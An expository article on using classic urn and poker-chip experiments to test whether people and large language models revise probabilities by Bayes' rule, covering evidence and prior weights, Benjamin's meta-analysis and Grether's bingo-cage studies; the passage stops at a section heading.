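# Testing whether language models update like Bayesians using classic urn experiments

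## Bayes' rule, urn problems and what a test of updating measures

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. It gives the probability of a hypothesis after an observation, based on how probable the hypothesis was beforehand and how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Since the 1960s psychologists, and later economists, have used the rule as a standard for human judgement, often with simple problems about drawing coloured chips or balls from urns. Researchers now give the same problems to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

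The psychologist Ward Edwards pioneered these experiments with his student Larry Phillips. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018), a review of the human evidence, quotes a typical problem that Edwards gave in 1968. Two urns each hold millions of poker chips. In one, 70% of the chips are red and 30% are blue; in the other, 30% are red and 70% are blue. Someone picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips from it, eight red and four blue. The task is to estimate the chance that the chips came from the mostly red urn. The correct answer is 97%, but Edwards reported that most people answer roughly 70% or 80%.

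### Working the problem in odds

The calculation is easiest in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. The prior, which is the probability before drawing any chips, is 50% for the mostly red urn, or odds of 1.

A red chip comes out of the mostly red urn with probability 0.7 and out of the mostly blue urn with probability 0.3. The ratio of these probabilities, 7/3 or about 2.33, is the likelihood ratio of a red chip. Under Bayes' rule, each red chip multiplies the odds that the urn is mostly red by 7/3, and each blue chip multiplies them by 3/7. The urn holds millions of chips, so taking a few out barely changes the proportions, and the same factors apply to every draw. Eight red chips raise the odds from 1 to (7/3)⁸, about 879, and four blue chips then lower them to (7/3)⁴, about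 29.6. The final probability, called the posterior, is therefore 29.6/30.6, or 97%.

In general form:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is the same whether the person sees the chips in order or hears only the totals. Eight red and four blue chips can appear in 495 orders, and this number multiplies the probability of the sample under both hypotheses, so it cancels. The probability of drawing eight reds and four blues in any order is 0.231 from the mostly red urn and about 0.008 from the other, and the ratio is still 29.6.

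Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log likelihood ratio + log prior odds

The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is 0 for a probability of 50%, positive above it and negative below. With natural logarithms, each red chip adds 0.85 to the log-odds and each blue chip subtracts 0.85, whatever came before. The change in probability, however, depends on the starting point. Starting from 50%, four red chips in a row would raise the probability to 70%, 84%, 93% and then 97%. The first chip adds twenty points and the fourth only four, although each carries the same evidence. The scale may also affect how people answer. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that people came closest to Bayes' rule when they gave their answers as odds on a logarithmic scale.

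Because a red chip and a blue chip cancel exactly, all that counts in Edwards's problem is the surplus of one colour over the other. If a proportion θ of the chips in the first urn is red and the same proportion θ of the chips in the second is blue, then

likelihood ratio = (θ / (1 − θ))^(number of red − number of blue)

and the size of the sample drops out. Few people find this natural. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky pointed out that two red chips out of two feel like far stronger evidence than 51 out of 100, yet the surplus is two in both cases and so is the strength of the evidence. With Edwards's urns either sample would justify a probability of 84%. Kahneman and Tversky suspected that people go by the proportion of red in the sample instead. In Edwards's sample that proportion is two thirds, which is not far from the usual answer.

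The shortcut holds only when the two urns mirror each other. If the second urn were half red and half blue, a red chip would multiply the odds by 7/5 and a blue chip by 3/5, so the two would no longer cancel. Eight red and four blue chips would then give the first urn a probability of 66%, while four red and no blue would give it 79%.

### Two weights for two kinds of error

An answer of 70% is too low, but "too low" is a poor measurement, since the same ten or twenty percentage points mean different things at different places on the scale. Most of the literature uses a generalised form of Bayes' rule that goes back to the economist David Grether's work of 1980:

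posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)ᶜ × (prior odds)ᵈ

The exponent c is the weight that a person in effect puts on the evidence, and d is the weight on the prior. Bayes' rule sets both to 1. When c is below 1, the person treats the evidence as weaker than it is and updates too little, which is called underinference, or conservatism in older papers. When c is above 1, the person updates too much, which is called overinference. When d is below 1, the person gives the prior too little weight. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, since "base rate" is another term for the prior in urn problems. A d above 1 has no accepted name because, as Benjamin remarks, it is rare.

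In Edwards's problem the prior odds are 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so d has no effect and c accounts for the whole error. The value of c is the logarithm of the person's reported odds divided by the logarithm of 29.6, the correct odds.

| Reported probability | Odds | Evidence weight c |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.41 |
| 97% | 29.6 | 1 |
| 99% | 99 | 1.36 |

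A person who answers 70% is giving odds of 7/3, which a single red chip would warrant. The sample has a surplus of four red chips, so the person has used a quarter of the evidence. Edwards, in *Conservatism in human information processing* (2013), the online edition of the 1968 essay, gave a rule of thumb that people need between two and five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation should. This corresponds to a c between 0.2 and 0.5, and Benjamin's pooled estimates from human experiments are also well below 1.

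The second weight, d, matters when the priors are unequal. If a ten-sided die determines the urn, and only one face selects the mostly red one, the prior odds are 1/9. The same twelve chips then give posterior odds of 29.6/9, or 3.3, which is a probability of 77%. Someone with c and d both at 0.5 would answer 64%. Someone with the same c who ignored the die (d = 0) would answer 84%, which is too high despite the underinference. Someone with c at 0.5 and d at about 0.23 would give the right answer because the two errors cancel.

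One consequence is that underinference and base-rate neglect are compatible. A person who neglects the prior may give the evidence too much weight relative to the prior, but Benjamin insists that the absolute sizes of the two weights matter too, and that a person can underweight both, as most people do. The other consequence is that a single answer to a problem with unequal priors cannot determine both weights. Experimenters isolate c by making the urns equally likely, and d by presenting evidence that favours neither urn, which in a mirrored problem means as many red chips as blue. Alternatively, they vary both the priors and the samples over many problems and fit the logarithmic form of the rule, in which c and d are the slopes of a linear relation. This procedure works for a language model's answers as well as for a person's.

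Benjamin uses c and d to describe how far answers depart from Bayes' rule, not as fixed traits that explain those answers. The same person may have one c with three chips and another with thirty. An estimate such as 0.4 therefore summarises behaviour on a particular set of problems. It does not establish whether the person misjudged the evidence from each chip, combined the evidence badly, or followed a rule unrelated to likelihoods.

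### A language model as the subject

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. More precisely, it assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or parts of words. A large language model does this with a neural network, a set of connected simple computing units whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens of text. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and a procedure adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more probable. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, give responses that people prefer, and solve problems whose answers a program can check.

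The system produces text by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text so far, and repeating. The text a user supplies at the start is the prompt. Edwards's problem can be used word for word as a prompt, which makes it easy to test a model in place of a human subject.

There are two ways to measure a model's answer. One is to ask for a percentage and record the number the model writes, its stated probability. The other, which has no counterpart with human subjects, is to look at the token probabilities, the numbers that the network computes before it picks a word. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a prompt ending "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:", and then compare the probability of "positive" with that of "negative". For the urns, the prompt could end with "The chips came from the urn that is mostly", and the comparison would be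 between "red" and "blue". The two methods may not agree.

In these experiments, updating usually means updating in context. When a researcher adds eight red and four blue chips to the prompt and the model's answer moves from 50% to 80%, the model's parameters don't change. The new text changes only the activity inside the network, and the effect ends with the conversation. The experiments therefore measure how a fixed model responds to evidence it reads, not how training data shaped it.

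How closely a model follows Bayes' rule depends greatly on whether it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each token it generates becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next, so intermediate steps can support a later conclusion. Users once had to prompt for such steps, but developers now train models to produce them by default. A model that must answer at once with a single number is like a person giving a gut reaction, while one that writes first can work through the calculation, raising 0.7/0.3 to the fourth power and converting the result into a percentage. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context, but that written reasoning and the ability to run code improve their performance drastically, to the point where they closely approximate posteriors that have no exact formula. A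 value of c for a language model therefore means little without a note of whether the model could write out its reasoning or run code before it answered.

In this literature, the word "belief" means less than it does in everyday speech. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring how far models' updates depart from Bayes' rule, takes the term from behavioural economics, where beliefs are estimates of the probability of some state of the world or future event. On this definition, a model's belief is the probability that a researcher elicits from it. An urn problem cannot settle whether anything in the network corresponds to a conviction, and a test of updating does not need to settle it.

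People test how models update because models now do work that consists largely of weighing evidence. In forecasting, they are close to the best humans. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters from the prediction platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance, and de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, cites a similar finding from the Forecasting Research Institute. A model that searches the web to answer questions reasons from the pages it retrieves, and it can give each page too much or too little weight. Models also propose hypotheses and interpret experiments in research, where Filbry and colleagues warn that a system that doesn't update by Bayes' rule could overreact to a noisy anomaly or drop a sound hypothesis too early. *Are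 LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) adds that knowing whether models approximate the rule internally is important for understanding and governing their behaviour. Forecasting scores alone cannot show this, because a good forecast may depend as much on what the model already knows about the world as on how it handles new information. The prompt for an urn problem, by contrast, contains every number needed for the answer.

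## Poker-chip experiments: how far people fall short of Bayes' rule

Edwards posed the two-urn problem as a hypothetical, but in dozens of experiments psychologists drew real chips from urns, or balls from bookbags, in front of participants. Most of these bookbag-and-poker-chip experiments, as researchers call them, date from 1964 to 1973. Psychologists then turned to the written scenarios that Kahneman and Tversky favoured. Economists took up the earlier method after Grether used it in 1980, but they built on one another's work and largely overlooked the older studies.

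### How the experiments worked

The experimenter told participants what each bag contained and how likely each bag was to be the one in use, so they had every number that Bayes' rule requires. In some experiments, participants saw the whole sample at once, or only heard the totals, and gave a single answer. In others, including those by Phillips and Edwards, they saw the chips one by one and revised their answer after each chip. In one of the pair's 1966 experiments, participants went through four sequences of twenty chips and learned after each sequence which bag the chips had come from. Their answers were closer to Bayes' rule at the end of the fourth sequence than at the end of the first, but still not extreme enough.

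Researchers usually scored answers by the "accuracy ratio", the reported log-odds divided by the correct log-odds. When the bags are equally likely, this ratio equals the evidence weight c, but with unequal priors it also depends on the prior weight d and can be misleading. In the earlier example with the ten-sided die, the person whose two errors cancel would have a perfect accuracy ratio of 1. Benjamin therefore estimated the two weights separately when he reanalysed the old data.

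### The pooled estimates

Benjamin's meta-analysis pools results from 16 papers. All of them used two urns that mirror each other and reported the average answers, along with the details needed to calculate the correct ones. To estimate c, Benjamin plotted the reported log-odds against the correct log-odds for problems in which the urns were equally likely. Perfect Bayesians would produce a line with a slope of 1.

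| Estimate | All experiments | Experiments that paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence weight c, slope across all samples | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Evidence weight c, average after a single draw | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Prior weight d | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The gap between 0.20 and 0.70 arises because a slope depends most on the problems with the most extreme correct answers, which is where people fall shortest. All nine papers that varied the sample size while holding the rest of the problem fixed found that c falls as the sample grows. Almost every study that varied the contents of the urns found that c also falls as the urns become more different from each other. The error is small after a single chip. With Edwards's urns, someone with a c of 0.70 would answer 64% after one red chip, when the correct answer is 70%.

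The 0.86 estimate for paid participants comes from only seven problems, and its standard error of 0.078 is too large to firmly rule out a true value of 1. Benjamin nonetheless concludes that people infer too little even from one draw, because most of the single-draw experiments outside the meta-analysis also suggest this.

The cleanest evidence on the prior weight, d, comes from samples that favour neither urn. The psychologist Dale Griffin and Tversky used such samples in one of their 1992 experiments. The first urn had a prior of 90%, and the chance of drawing an *a* was 0.6 from that urn and 0.4 from the other. When a sample of ten contained five *a*s and five *b*s, the evidence cancelled out and the correct answer was still 90%. The median answer was 60%, which corresponds to a d of only 0.18. The median was 70% with six *a*s and 85% with seven, while the correct answers were 95% and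 98%. Both medians were below the 90% prior, even though these samples favoured the first urn.

Few experiments include such balanced samples, so Benjamin estimated d in two steps. Using the problems with equal priors, he first fitted an equation that predicts people's responses to a sample from its size, its proportions and the contents of the urns. For each problem with unequal priors, he then used this equation to predict what people would have answered if the priors had been equal, and subtracted the predicted log-odds from the log-odds they reported. The remainder is the part of the answer that came from the prior, and its slope on the log prior odds is d. He used two steps because c varies across problems in the data, whereas a simpler single regression would have assumed the same c for all of them.

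Paid participants had a higher c and a lower d than the full set. The paid and unpaid experiments also differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that payment makes people neglect the prior.

When people see chips one at a time, each answer becomes the prior for the next chip. Across the experiments that analysed updating this way, Benjamin found an average c of 0.53 and an average d of 0.88. The estimates ranged from 0.25 to 1.23 for c and from 0.51 to 1.88 for d. In several studies, between a third and a half of participants did not change their answer at all after a new signal, and in most of these studies the other participants still updated too little.

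Feedback can improve people's answers without improving their reasoning. In 1975, Donnell and DuCharme told participants the correct probability after each of 60 problems. The participants stopped underinferring, with most of the change coming in the first ten problems. But when they were then given a new kind of problem, which untrained participants tend to get right, they overinferred. Donnell and DuCharme concluded that the participants had learned to give more extreme numbers and were no better at drawing inferences.

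### Card decks and the neglect of sample size

In 1972, Kahneman and Tversky used a set of hypothetical problems to show how little sample size can affect people's probability estimates. In one deck, two thirds of the cards are marked *a* and one third *b* (Benjamin's labels for the original letters), and in a second deck the proportions are reversed. Someone picks a deck at random and draws some cards, and the participant estimates the probability that the cards came from the mostly-*a* deck. Each *a* doubles the odds of that deck and each *b* halves them. Different groups saw samples of different sizes, always with twice as many *a*s as *b*s.

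| Sample | Correct odds | Correct probability | Median answer | Evidence weight c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 *a*, 2 *b* | 4 | 80% | 68% | 0.54 |
| 8 *a*, 4 *b* | 16 | 94% | 70% | 0.31 |
| 40 *a*, 20 *b* | about 1 million | 99.9999% | 70% | 0.06 |

The answers barely changed, so c dropped by almost a factor of nine. Kahneman and Tversky also changed the contents of the decks, which made no difference either. With proportions of five sixths and one sixth, each *a* multiplied the odds by five, yet the median was 70% for all three samples. These answers fit their suspicion that people judge by the proportion in the sample, which was 67% here.

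This is an extreme result. In most experiments people pay some attention to sample size, and Griffin and Tversky tried to measure how much. They gave each participant twelve problems with samples of 3 to 33 draws and the same pair of equally likely sources, one producing an *a* 60% of the time and the other 40%. In a mirrored problem like this, the correct log-odds are proportional to the surplus of *a*s over *b*s, and the surplus is a product of two parts:

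surplus = (surplus / sample size) × sample size

The part in brackets depends only on the proportions in the sample. Under Bayes' rule both parts have an exponent of 1. Griffin and Tversky let the exponents vary and reported 0.81 for the proportion and 0.31 for the sample size. When Benjamin ran the regression on the medians printed in their paper, he got 1.02 and 0.17. He and Griffin corresponded but could not explain the difference. Both pairs support the conclusion that people give sample size too little weight, as do the exponents of 0.85 and 0.41 from Benjamin's pooled data. Doubling a sample while keeping its proportions should double the log-odds, but they rise by only 12% with an exponent of 0.17 and by 33% with 0.41.

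Four of the twelve problems have a surplus of three *a*s (three out of three, four out of five, six out of nine and ten out of seventeen), so the correct answer to each is 77%. Benjamin's re-estimated equation implies typical answers of about 87%, 77%, 68% and 61%. People therefore update too much on the same evidence when it comes as a short, unbroken run, and far too little when it comes as a narrow majority in a longer sample.

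### When people update too much

Overinference also occurs when the two urns are similar. In another of their experiments, Griffin and Tversky kept the chance of drawing an *a* from the first urn at 0.6 and set the chance for the second urn at 0.25 in one set of problems and 0.5 in the other. Each sample had twelve draws.

| *a*s in the sample | Second urn 0.25: correct | Median answer | Second urn 0.5: correct | Median answer |
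|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95% | 60% | 54% | 55% |
| 8 | 99% | 70% | 64% | 66% |
| 9 | 99.8% | 80% | 72% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 90% | 80% | 85% |

Changing the second urn shifts the correct answers by 20 to 41 percentage points, but people's median answers by only four or five. People seem to have judged the sample mainly against the first urn, which made them much too cautious when the urns were very different and slightly too bold when they were similar. Their answers correspond to values of c from 0.14 to 0.29 with the dissimilar urns and from about 1.1 to 1.3 with the similar ones.

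The older literature contains few cases like this because it rarely tested weak evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) point out that the majority colour never made up less than 60% of an urn in the single-draw experiments with mirrored urns that Benjamin surveyed. They filled the gap with an online experiment on 500 people. A computer chose a green or a purple deck with equal probability and showed the participant the suit of one card from it. The decks mirrored each other, with more spades in one and more diamonds in the other. Across 16 levels of evidence strength, the correct answer ranged from 50.5% to 95.3%. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards so that participants would have no obvious round answer. A few randomly chosen participants could win $100 instead of $10, and more accurate answers improved their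 chances.

For the strongest cards, participants behaved as if the evidence were about two thirds as strong as it was, in line with the older experiments. For the weakest, they behaved as if it were more than twice as strong. The switch came at decks with a 64% majority. A simple curve fits the averages:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

where strength is the size of the log likelihood ratio. On this curve, a card that justifies 95% leads to an answer of about 88%, while a card that justifies 55% leads to one between 56% and 57%. The overreaction is large as a ratio but amounts to only a point or two of probability. It isn't just a reluctance to answer 50%, since 96% of the participants who saw a completely uninformative card gave exactly that answer.

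Augenblick and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500 new participants and priors of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2. The pattern held, and base-rate neglect was slight, with an average d of 0.98. Benjamin's conclusion that underinference is "by far the dominant direction of bias" therefore partly reflects which urns experimenters chose.

People's errors depend on the question they are asked as well as the evidence they see. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave people the same information and asked them either to infer the underlying state or to make a forecast. People underreacted when they inferred the state and overreacted when they made forecasts.

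### Explanations of the errors

Psychologists in the 1960s already suspected that people apply Bayes' rule correctly but to the wrong likelihoods, because they overestimate how often unlikely samples occur. In one experiment that Benjamin describes, students estimated the probability of being behind after 150 rounds of a bet with a 90% chance of winning 10 cents and a 10% chance of losing 50 cents. Their average answer was 24%, but the correct answer is 0.3%. Someone who makes this mistake will find a mostly red sample from a mostly blue urn less surprising than they should, and will learn too little from it.

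Peterson, DuCharme and Edwards tested this explanation in 1968. They asked 24 undergraduates to estimate how probable various samples were and to judge which urn various samples had come from. When they applied Bayes' rule to the students' own estimates of the likelihoods, the results closely matched the students' judgements about the urns. Another study, with 17 participants, found much the same. Both studies are small, but they support the explanation, which accounts well for why large samples have so little effect. It fails for a single draw, however. If 70% of the chips in a bag are red, the chance of drawing a red one is 70%, and it is hard to believe that people get this wrong. Yet people infer too little from one strong card and too much from one weak card.

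Phillips and Edwards preferred a different explanation, that people understand each piece of evidence but combine the pieces badly. They modelled this as a fixed c below 1, but c is not fixed in the results above. It falls when samples are larger or the urns differ more, and it rises above 1 when the evidence is weak.

A more specific version of the idea is that people average where Bayes' rule adds, so they settle somewhere between their current belief and whatever the new evidence would suggest on its own. Weak evidence in favour of a hypothesis can then lower a strong belief in it, as happened to Griffin and Tversky's participants with the 90% prior. In Troutman and Shanteau's 1977 experiment, even an empty sample lowered belief. Participants who had seen two white beads gave one of two boxes an average probability of 69.9%, which fell to 66.9% after the experimenter drew a "sample" of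 no beads. But in similar experiments in 2004, LaBella and Koehler found that people who saw beads in sequence ignored those that favoured neither box. Averaging also cannot explain overinference from a single weak card, because any average of 50% and the correct answer falls short of the correct answer.

People may also dislike giving answers close to 0% or 100%. DuCharme argued for this in 1970, after finding that answers were almost exactly right when the correct probability was between about 27% and 73%, and too moderate outside that range. This dislike probably contributes to underinference, but it can't fully explain it, because people responded differently to Griffin and Tversky's four samples with a surplus of three even though the correct answer was the same for all four.

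*Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023) attributes the errors to mental noise. It argues that people who find a problem too hard to solve exactly shift their answers part of the way toward an intermediate default, which in an urn problem is 50%. After each answer, participants stated how certain they were that the correct probability lay within one percentage point of it. They admitted some uncertainty in more than 90% of the updating problems. The more uncertain they were, the closer their answers were to 50% and the less they responded to both the evidence and the prior.

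A correlation like this could arise because some people are worse at the task and know it. Enke and Graeber therefore made the problems harder, for instance by writing the numbers as algebraic expressions. Participants became less certain, and their answers moved further towards 50%. In a 2019 version of the study, they also manipulated the default, and they regard the results as evidence that uncertainty has a causal role. The noise account explains underinference and base-rate neglect together, but with equal priors, a pull towards 50% can only produce underinference.

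Augenblick and colleagues also attribute the errors to noisy judgement, but they assume a different default. In their account, people can easily tell which deck a card favours but have only a rough idea of how strongly, so they move their estimate of the strength towards a middling value. That value is too high for weak evidence and too low for strong evidence, which predicts the switch they observed. The account also predicts that people with noisier judgement will make larger errors in both directions. Participants who gave more erratic answers, had less practice or scored lower on a short reasoning test did make larger errors in both directions.

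Even this account leaves out the effect of sample size. In the same experiment, participants reacted less to several cards than to one card of equal total strength, and the shortfall was about the same for weak and strong evidence, which suggests a separate cause. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) give attention a larger role in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*. In their model, people first reduce the problem to its most salient features and then process those features imprecisely.

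No single one of these accounts explains all the results. The best current reading is that people misjudge how large samples behave, have only a vague sense of how strong evidence is, and underuse priors, and that how much each error contributes depends on the problem. Some participants may also have doubted the experimenter's description of the urns, which would make a smaller update reasonable.

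### The same statistics as an urn and as a story

Wording can change people's answers even when the numbers stay the same. In the well-known cab problem, 15% of a city's cabs are green, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was green. The correct probability that it was green is 41%. When the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel gave the problem to high school graduates, the most common answer was 80%, which ignores the prior. Tversky and Kahneman found that people neglected the prior far less when it was presented as green cabs' share of accidents, which made it seem causally relevant to the case.

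In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) compared an urn problem with the same kind of problem told as a story. They assigned 379 participants at the University of Siena to one of three versions, each with two possible answers, and paid them according to their accuracy. In the urn version, participants judged which of two urns a series of balls came from. In the story version, they judged which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. The third version told the same story but replaced its irrelevant clues with a message that there was no new information.

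The probabilities were identical in all three, and participants knew them. In each of ten rounds, the signal had a 45% chance of pointing to the truth, a 30% chance of pointing the wrong way, and a 25% chance of pointing to neither side. A signal that favours one side has a likelihood ratio of 0.45/0.30, or 1.5. A single draw from urns split 60 to 40 has the same ratio, and the curve from the card experiment predicts mild overinference at that strength. Albertazzi and colleagues did find overreaction, among other errors, after such signals. A neutral signal, such as a white ball or a clue that mentions neither suspect, has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave participants' beliefs unchanged.

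| After a neutral signal | Story | Urn | Story with "no information" messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that changed | 76.3% | 63.6% | 61.7% |
| Average change, in percentage points | 14.2 | 10.3 | 5.1 |
| Participants whose answers best fit a rule of returning to 50% | 36.7% | 21.6% | 8.9% |

Many of the changes were jumps to exactly 50%, sometimes from beliefs far from it. In the notation of c and d, a jump to 50% after a neutral signal means d is zero. Someone who has seen four more clues against one suspect than against the other should be 84% sure that the first is guilty, but an irrelevant clue could move them back to 50%.

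The clearest difference is between the two versions of the story. Jumps to 50% were between 15 and 28 percentage points more common after irrelevant clues than after plain messages, whether the earlier evidence was balanced or favoured one suspect by up to four clues. The difference between the story and the urn is less certain. Changes after a neutral signal were significantly larger and more frequent in the story, but when Albertazzi and colleagues compared jumps to 50% at each level of earlier evidence, the differences were small and not statistically significant.

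The jumps also seem to have been more than a passing way of saying "I don't know", because people then updated, on average, as though they had never seen the earlier evidence. Albertazzi and colleagues looked at cases where an informative signal came straight after a jump, and compared the next answer with two predictions, one starting from 50% and the other from the belief before the jump. In the urn version, answers were on average 1.7 points from the first prediction and 15.6 points from the second. In the story version, the gaps were 3.8 and 18.9 points.

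## Grether's bingo cages: what paid choices reveal about beliefs

David Grether, an economist at the California Institute of Technology, went back to balls and containers in the late 1970s, partly because wording could strongly affect people's answers. At the time, the best-known evidence of base-rate neglect came from an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky that used personality sketches. Participants read a sketch of one man from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and judged how probable it was that he was an engineer. Some read that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others read the reverse. Both sets of participants gave nearly the same answers.

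A sketch has no known likelihood ratio, because nobody knows exactly how much more likely engineers are than lawyers to enjoy carpentry and mathematical puzzles. No single answer is therefore correct. Comparing the two sets of participants partly solves this problem, because the change of prior should shift the odds by a factor of (7/3)², or about 5.4, whatever the likelihood ratio is. But the comparison still assumes that participants believe someone picked the sketch at random. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, argued that random sampling is crucial to whether people see the problem as one of revising a probability. When participants drew the sketches themselves, their answers came closer to Bayes' rule.

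In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) quote Grether's 1978 objection that verbal descriptions make it hard to control what information people receive. Grether also doubted that findings based on such descriptions applied to economic decisions. He responded by using real balls, making the random draws in front of the participants, and paying some of them for correct answers.

### Six draws from an unknown cage

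*Are People Bayesian?* (El-Gamal and Grether, 1995) describes an experiment run at four colleges in the Los Angeles area. Cage A held six balls, four marked N and two marked G. Cage B held three of each. A separate "prior cage" held balls numbered 1 to 6. Before each round, the experimenter announced whether two, three or four of these numbers would select cage A, so the prior probability of cage A was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. The experimenter then drew a number without revealing it and drew six balls with replacement from the selected cage. The students saw the results on a blackboard and wrote down which cage they thought had produced them.

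In each room the students elected a monitor, who inspected the equipment and watched the draws to check that the experimenters were telling the truth. Students in one room received a flat fee, while those in the other earned a $10 bonus if they named the right cage in one randomly selected round. Nobody learned which answers were correct until the end of the session, after 14 to 21 rounds.

An N ball multiplies the odds of cage A by (2/3)/(1/2), or 4/3, and a G ball multiplies them by (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3. Replacing one G in the sample with an N therefore doubles the odds. Raising the prior from 1/3 to 1/2, or from 1/2 to 2/3, also doubles them, so one step in the prior is worth exactly one ball. This is why the same numbers recur along the diagonals of Grether's table of correct answers, which Dickinson and Drummond, in *The Effects of Total Sleep Deprivation on Bayesian Updating*, reprint:

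| Prior for cage A | 0 N | 1 N | 2 N | 3 N | 4 N | 5 N | 6 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 4% | 8% | 15% | 26% | 41% | 58% | 74% |
| 1/2 | 8% | 15% | 26% | 41% | 58% | 74% | 85% |
| 2/3 | 15% | 26% | 41% | 58% | 74% | 85% | 92% |

The most useful samples have the same proportions as one of the cages, because anyone who judges by resemblance alone will choose that cage even when the prior makes the other more likely. A sample with four Ns matches cage A, and its likelihood ratio is (4/3)⁴ × (2/3)², or 1.40 in favour of A. With a prior of 1/3 for cage A, the prior odds are 1/2, so the posterior odds are 0.70, the probability of cage A is only 41%, and the right choice is B. A sample with three Ns matches cage B and has a likelihood ratio of 0.70. With a prior of 2/3 for cage A, the posterior odds are 1.40, the probability of cage A is 58%, and the right choice is A.

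Grether could compare these cases with others that are just as hard. The table contains six situations in which the more probable cage leads by odds of 1.40 to 1. In two of them the resemblance points to the right cage, in two it points to the wrong one, and in two the sample matches neither cage. The counts that El-Gamal and Grether print for all 257 students give the following results:

| N balls | Prior for cage A | Cage that the sample matches | Correct choice | Share of choices that were correct |
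|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/2 | A | A | 79% |
| 3 | 1/2 | B | B | 86% |
| 5 | 1/3 | neither | A | 75% |
| 2 | 2/3 | neither | B | 77% |
| 4 | 1/3 | A | B | 62% |
| 3 | 2/3 | B | A | 57% |

The students did worst when the sample resembled the less likely cage. Most still chose correctly, so they can't all have been ignoring the prior. After four Ns, they chose cage A 38% of the time when its prior was 1/3, 79% when it was 1/2 and 90% when it was 2/3.

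These percentages don't show that an exact match has extra influence on students' choices. A student who merely gave the prior too little weight would also fail in the last two rows and do well in the other four. Separating the two explanations requires a regression that uses all the samples.

### Grether's regression

In a Grether regression on choices, each situation gets a score in favour of cage A:

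score = b₀ + b₁ × log likelihood ratio + b₂ × log prior odds + b₃ × (1 if the sample matches cage A) + b₄ × (1 if the sample matches cage B)

The probability that the subject chooses A is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so a score of 0 means an even chance of either choice. This is a logit regression, which allows for people in the same situation choosing differently. For a Bayesian, b₁ equals b₂ and the other coefficients are zero. If people give the sample more weight than the prior, b₁ is larger than b₂. If an exact match between the sample and a cage further increases the chance that people choose that cage, b₃ is positive and b₄ is negative.

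Grether's estimates generally had this last pattern, and in most of his groups b₁ was larger than b₂. But in *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model*, Grether (1980) concluded only that the psychologists' prediction held for subjects who were inexperienced or had no financial motive. He found the evidence less clear for the others.

The coefficients b₁ and b₂ estimate the evidence weight c and the prior weight d, each divided by the amount of noise in the choices. A subject with c and d both at 1 who often makes mistakes will produce small coefficients, and so will a careful subject who gives little weight to either the evidence or the prior. Only the ratio b₁/b₂ has a clear meaning, because the noise cancels and leaves c/d.

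Dickinson and Drummond replicated Grether's task with 24 adults in a sleep laboratory, testing them once when they were rested and once after 22 to 24 hours awake. A correct answer paid $12 and a wrong one $2. They used a probit regression, which differs from a logit only in the shape of the curve.

| | Weight on the sample (b₁) | Weight on the prior (b₂) | Ratio | Correct cage named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
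| Rested | 2.20 | 1.46 | 1.5 | 67–68% |
| After a night without sleep | 1.01 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 67–68% |

Rested subjects gave the sample more weight than the prior, as Grether's did, although the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). Tired subjects weighted the two about equally, as Bayes' rule requires, but didn't name the right cage any more often than rested subjects. Dickinson and Drummond conclude that lack of sleep reduces the weight people put on new evidence. Some of the fall in both coefficients could instead come from noisier choices. Noise alone would not change the ratio of the coefficients, but with 144 choices in each condition, that ratio is uncertain.

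Paying subjects had a clearer effect. In *Financial Incentive Effects and Individual Decision-making* (1981), Grether reported that subjects with a financial stake often gave qualitatively different responses from those without one. In *Testing Bayes Rule and the Representativeness Heuristic* (1992), he found three times as many nonsensical or incoherent answers when subjects were not paid for accuracy. Most subjects behaved reasonably with or without pay, so payment may help mainly by reducing the number of absurd answers, which can badly distort an average.

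The 1992 experiments also weakened the original finding. The evidence that exact matches have an extra effect on judgments was much more equivocal than in 1980, and Benjamin's pooled data from poker-chip experiments show no clear sign of such an effect. In one of the new experiments people gave the prior too little weight, and in another they gave it too much. Subjects also seemed to change strategy depending on the sample they saw, even when the problems were mathematically equivalent. Grether called this unsettling, and because the cages were real and the draws visible, he couldn't attribute it to the wording of the problems.

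### Sorting subjects by their cutoffs

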